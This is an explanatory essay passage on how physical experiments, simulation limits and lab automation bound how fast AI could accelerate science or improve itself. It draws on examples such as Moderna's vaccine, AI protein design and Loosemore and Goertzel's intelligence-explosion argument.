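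rounds × (physical time + thinking time / N)

where *N* is how many times faster than the team an AI can think. The table uses invented but plausible figures.

| Step | Human team | AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast | The same AI with a faster laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing | 40 days | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Ordering materials | 10 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| Building | 10 days | 10 days | 4 days |
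| Testing | 15 days | 15 days | 5 days |
| Learning from the result | 25 days | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |
| **Five rounds** | **500 days** | **175 days** | **60 days** |
| **Speed-up** | | **2.9 times** | **8.3 times** |

Thinking a million times as fast, rather than a thousand times, would save only another hour and a half per round. Better designs would help far more if they cut the number of rounds from five to two. The AI with the faster laboratory would then finish in 24 days, about 21 times as fast as the human team. So the quality of an AI's thought can matter more than its speed once physical steps take up most of the time.

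Thinking can already take up a tiny share of a project's time. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, though the design was that quick only because of years of earlier research.

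### From mathematics to proteins

Mathematics has almost no physical steps, because a computer can state a problem, search for a proof and check it. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how quickly such fields now move. OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and in October 2026 published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's models had already disproved Paul Erdős's famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

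DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also looked at the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest network in which each node has a limited number of links and any node can reach any other in a limited number of steps. A public table lists the records for 126 versions of the problem. By October 7, researchers had broken records 192 times in 2026, in 80 of those versions. The surge came just as AI-assisted methods arrived, but the update log is incomplete and does not prove that AI caused it.

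In protein design, a laboratory still has to make and test what the computer proposes. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to stick to five targets, many of them relevant to medicine. The model wrote code that generated the proteins' shapes. Specialised programs then helped supply the sequences of chemical building blocks and choose which designs to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that the laboratory tested 322 candidates and that 35, or 10.9%, stuck to their targets. Of these, 18 stuck to an immune-signalling protein and only one to a receptor for nerve growth factor. RFdiffusion, an earlier specialised tool, had higher reported success rates, but such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and define success.

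A design method that fails nine times out of ten can still save a lot of time. If each design has an 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 at once has a 90% chance of finding at least one working design in a single round. For the hardest target, where the success rate was probably below 2%, the laboratory would need to test about 150 designs to have the same chance.

The designs also worked better when they stayed close to known proteins. When OpenAI's models redesigned the parts of existing antibodies that grip their target, 128 of 182 still bound, or 70%. For new proteins with three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 bound, or 13%. Chan and colleagues expect biology to depend more than programming or mathematics on slow, noisy and expensive feedback from the real world.

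### What a computer can simulate

Simulation can replace many experiments when scientists know the relevant physical laws and can solve the equations accurately enough. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, because simulations had ruled out most of the poor ones. Even in this mature field, engineers tested the best designs.

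Chemistry is harder, although physicists have known the equations that govern electrons since the 1920s. An exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing a molecule's electrons among its orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. If there are *M* orbitals and *n* electrons of each of the two spins, the number of arrangements is

(M! / (n! × (M − n)!))²

The table gives the results for some simple fuels, using the smallest standard set of orbitals for each atom.

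| Molecule | Carbon atoms | Electrons | Orbitals | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 1 | 10 | 9 | 16,000 |
| Propane | 3 | 26 | 23 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Butane | 4 | 34 | 30 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Hexane | 6 | 50 | 44 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

In 2024 Hong Gao and colleagues did the full calculation for propane. Adding one carbon atom and two hydrogens to make butane multiplies the number of arrangements by about 11,000. Rod logic's calculated energy efficiency is about 4,000 times that of today's chips, so even with rod logic, butane would take more energy than propane does today. For hexane, storing one number per arrangement would take far more memory than all the world's computers have. Large quantum computers, which have not yet been built, might avoid much of this growth.

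Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common kind takes about eight times as much computation when a molecule doubles in size, so calculations on hundreds of atoms are routine. But the energies it gives are often wrong by several kilocalories per mole, and reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. An error of 3 kilocalories per mole, about a thirtieth of the strength of a carbon-carbon bond, makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 160 at room temperature. This is why the researchers who placed carbon atoms on silicon had to find out by experiment which bond would break.

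Better software can reduce these errors. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network on very accurate calculations for small molecules. With it, a method that needs little computation was accurate to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole for similar molecules. An AI might extend this to much larger structures, but it would need experiments to find out where the method failed.

Simulation can also be slower than nature. To follow the motion of a protein, a computer has to recalculate the forces on every atom about every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds of simulated time. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built for this work, simulates roughly 100 microseconds a day for a million atoms. At that rate, simulating one second would take about 27 years. A bacterium has at least ten thousand times as many atoms and can divide in 20 minutes.

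AlphaFold avoids this problem by predicting a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It learned to do so from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over five decades. It replaces many experiments, but only because these measurements already existed, and few other fields have a comparable collection.

More computing power helps even less with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast double every two days, starting with measurements ten times as accurate extends the forecast by less than a week. Those measurements would need better instruments, which an AI cannot build by thinking alone.

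### Laboratories that run themselves

An AI that needs experiments could run them with robots. In 2020 a team at the University of Liverpool put a mobile robot to work in an ordinary chemistry laboratory, where it did 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst six times as active as the one it started with. Its software used the results of each batch of experiments to choose the next. People took about two years to set up the system.

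In 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds of about 6,000 each and cut the cost by about 40%, so the robots increased the number of tests run at once far more than the number of rounds. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

Judging experimental results can be harder than producing them. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes powders for new materials, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials, partly because the automatic analysis of its X-ray measurements was unreliable. An AI that learned from such errors would go wrong faster than a slower laboratory would.

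Robots also lack much of people's hands-on skill. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) describes a chemist who knows from a change of colour that a reaction has finished, or who handles a pipette differently when a liquid is thick. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of 12 scientific workplaces, found that people used AI mostly for desk work. They kept it out of hands-on work because mistakes could ruin valuable experiments, the spaces were awkward, and AI lacked the practical knowledge that scientists gain by doing the work. Better robots might overcome these problems, but DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where materials and procedures are standard. They can do much less for work that needs a telescope, a particle accelerator or a rare event.

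### Sandberg's bottlenecks

The futurist Anders Sandberg once asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and suggested seven possibilities. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) answered each of them in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, which considers whether AI could go from human level to 100 or 1,000 times that level, mostly through faster thought.

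| Possible bottleneck | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment (two items) | Governments and companies would rush to fund a working human-level AI | Money shortens the building of a chip factory only so far |
| Gathering data by experiment | Cleverer and smaller experiments would be faster | Some experiments have to follow others |
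| Complexity of software | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware | Somebody has to make that hardware |
| Shortage of hardware | This would slow only the start, because costs keep falling | Costs fall at the speed of manufacturing |
| Bandwidth | AI systems could divide most research into separate parts | A single mind's working memory might be hard to enlarge |
| Delays from the speed of light | Nerve signals are so slow that a machine has plenty of room to speed up | Little, for a thousandfold gain |

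Several of the replies deal with one bottleneck by assuming another can be solved. For example, software problems don't matter if faster hardware is available, and faster hardware is available if experiments can go quickly. The case therefore depends heavily on the reply about experiments.

Loosemore and Goertzel argued that companies complain about a shortage of good scientists, not that nature is too slow. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if both the supply of scientists and the speed of experiments limited research at the same time, but sensible budgeting would produce that result. A laboratory with idle equipment and too few scientists would spend more on scientists until both were about equally scarce. The argument is good evidence that more scientists would speed up research, but weak evidence that they could speed it up a thousandfold. In their summary, Loosemore and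 Goertzel predicted a thousand years of new science in one year only if the speed of physical experiments did not become a significant factor, which is the point in dispute.

### Ways to wait less

Running tests in parallel can shorten an experiment, but only up to a point. Moderna gave its vaccine or a placebo to about 30,000 volunteers and waited until enough of them had caught covid to compare the two groups. Ten times as many volunteers would have produced the same number of infections in about a tenth of the time. But the second dose came 28 days after the first, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after that, so the final trial would have taken at least three months or so with any number of volunteers. Loosemore and Goertzel also concede that some processes can't be sped up by doing more in parallel.

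Smaller experiments can be much faster because the time a molecule takes to drift through a liquid grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule takes about eight minutes to drift a millimetre through water but only a twentieth of a second to drift a hundredth of a millimetre. Making a reaction chamber a hundred times narrower can therefore speed up mixing ten thousandfold. However, a smaller chamber does not make a cell divide sooner, and a process that works in a tiny drop may fail in a factory.

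Choosing tests well can save even more. Suppose one of a million hypotheses is true. Finding it takes about 1,400 tests if each rules out 1% of the remaining hypotheses, but only 20 if each rules out half. Yudkowsky described this limit, which arises because a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information. A good planner could run all 20 tests at once by numbering the hypotheses and using each test to check one binary digit of the true hypothesis's number.

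This works only if the true hypothesis is on the list. When a result surprises everyone, someone has to think of new hypotheses and design a test for them before the next experiment can begin. An AI would do the thinking quickly, but each surprise would still require one more round in the laboratory. Such surprises are probably the main reason research on something really new takes many rounds.

An AI without robots could hire people. Amodei expects AI systems to tell human staff which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. The AI would then not need a robot body, but the work would still go at human speed. People would also become scarce. The world had about 9 million human researchers in 2018, while one company's chips might run 20 million AI researchers. If every human researcher did lab work for these AI systems, each would serve more than two of them, and training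 more technicians would take months or years.

### The embodied bottleneck

Genewein and colleagues argue that new concepts must be tested against physical reality before they can improve predictions, and they call this the "embodied bottleneck." An AI might propose new physical laws at digital speed, but it could confirm them only as fast as it could run the experiments. The researchers give three reasons: chemical reactions have fixed rates, heavy objects take time to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely for long. This bottleneck matters most if the abstraction barrier exists and AI needs new concepts to go far beyond humans.

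Waiting for physical experiments would slow hardware research far more than software research, which does not depend on growing cells or crystals. It would also limit how fast an AI improves more than how intelligent it eventually becomes, because slow experiments still produce results. It would limit the AI's eventual intelligence only where nobody can make a measurement at all, and few such cases seem likely to matter for building a better AI.

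Even after an experiment succeeds, people have to adopt the result. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factories little gain for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, until owners rebuilt their factories around it.

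This is a good reason to doubt that AI would transform hospitals or construction within months. It applies less to self-improvement, because an AI company can use a better model in its own research without waiting for anyone else. A self-improving AI would depend on slower organisations mainly when it needed more hardware.
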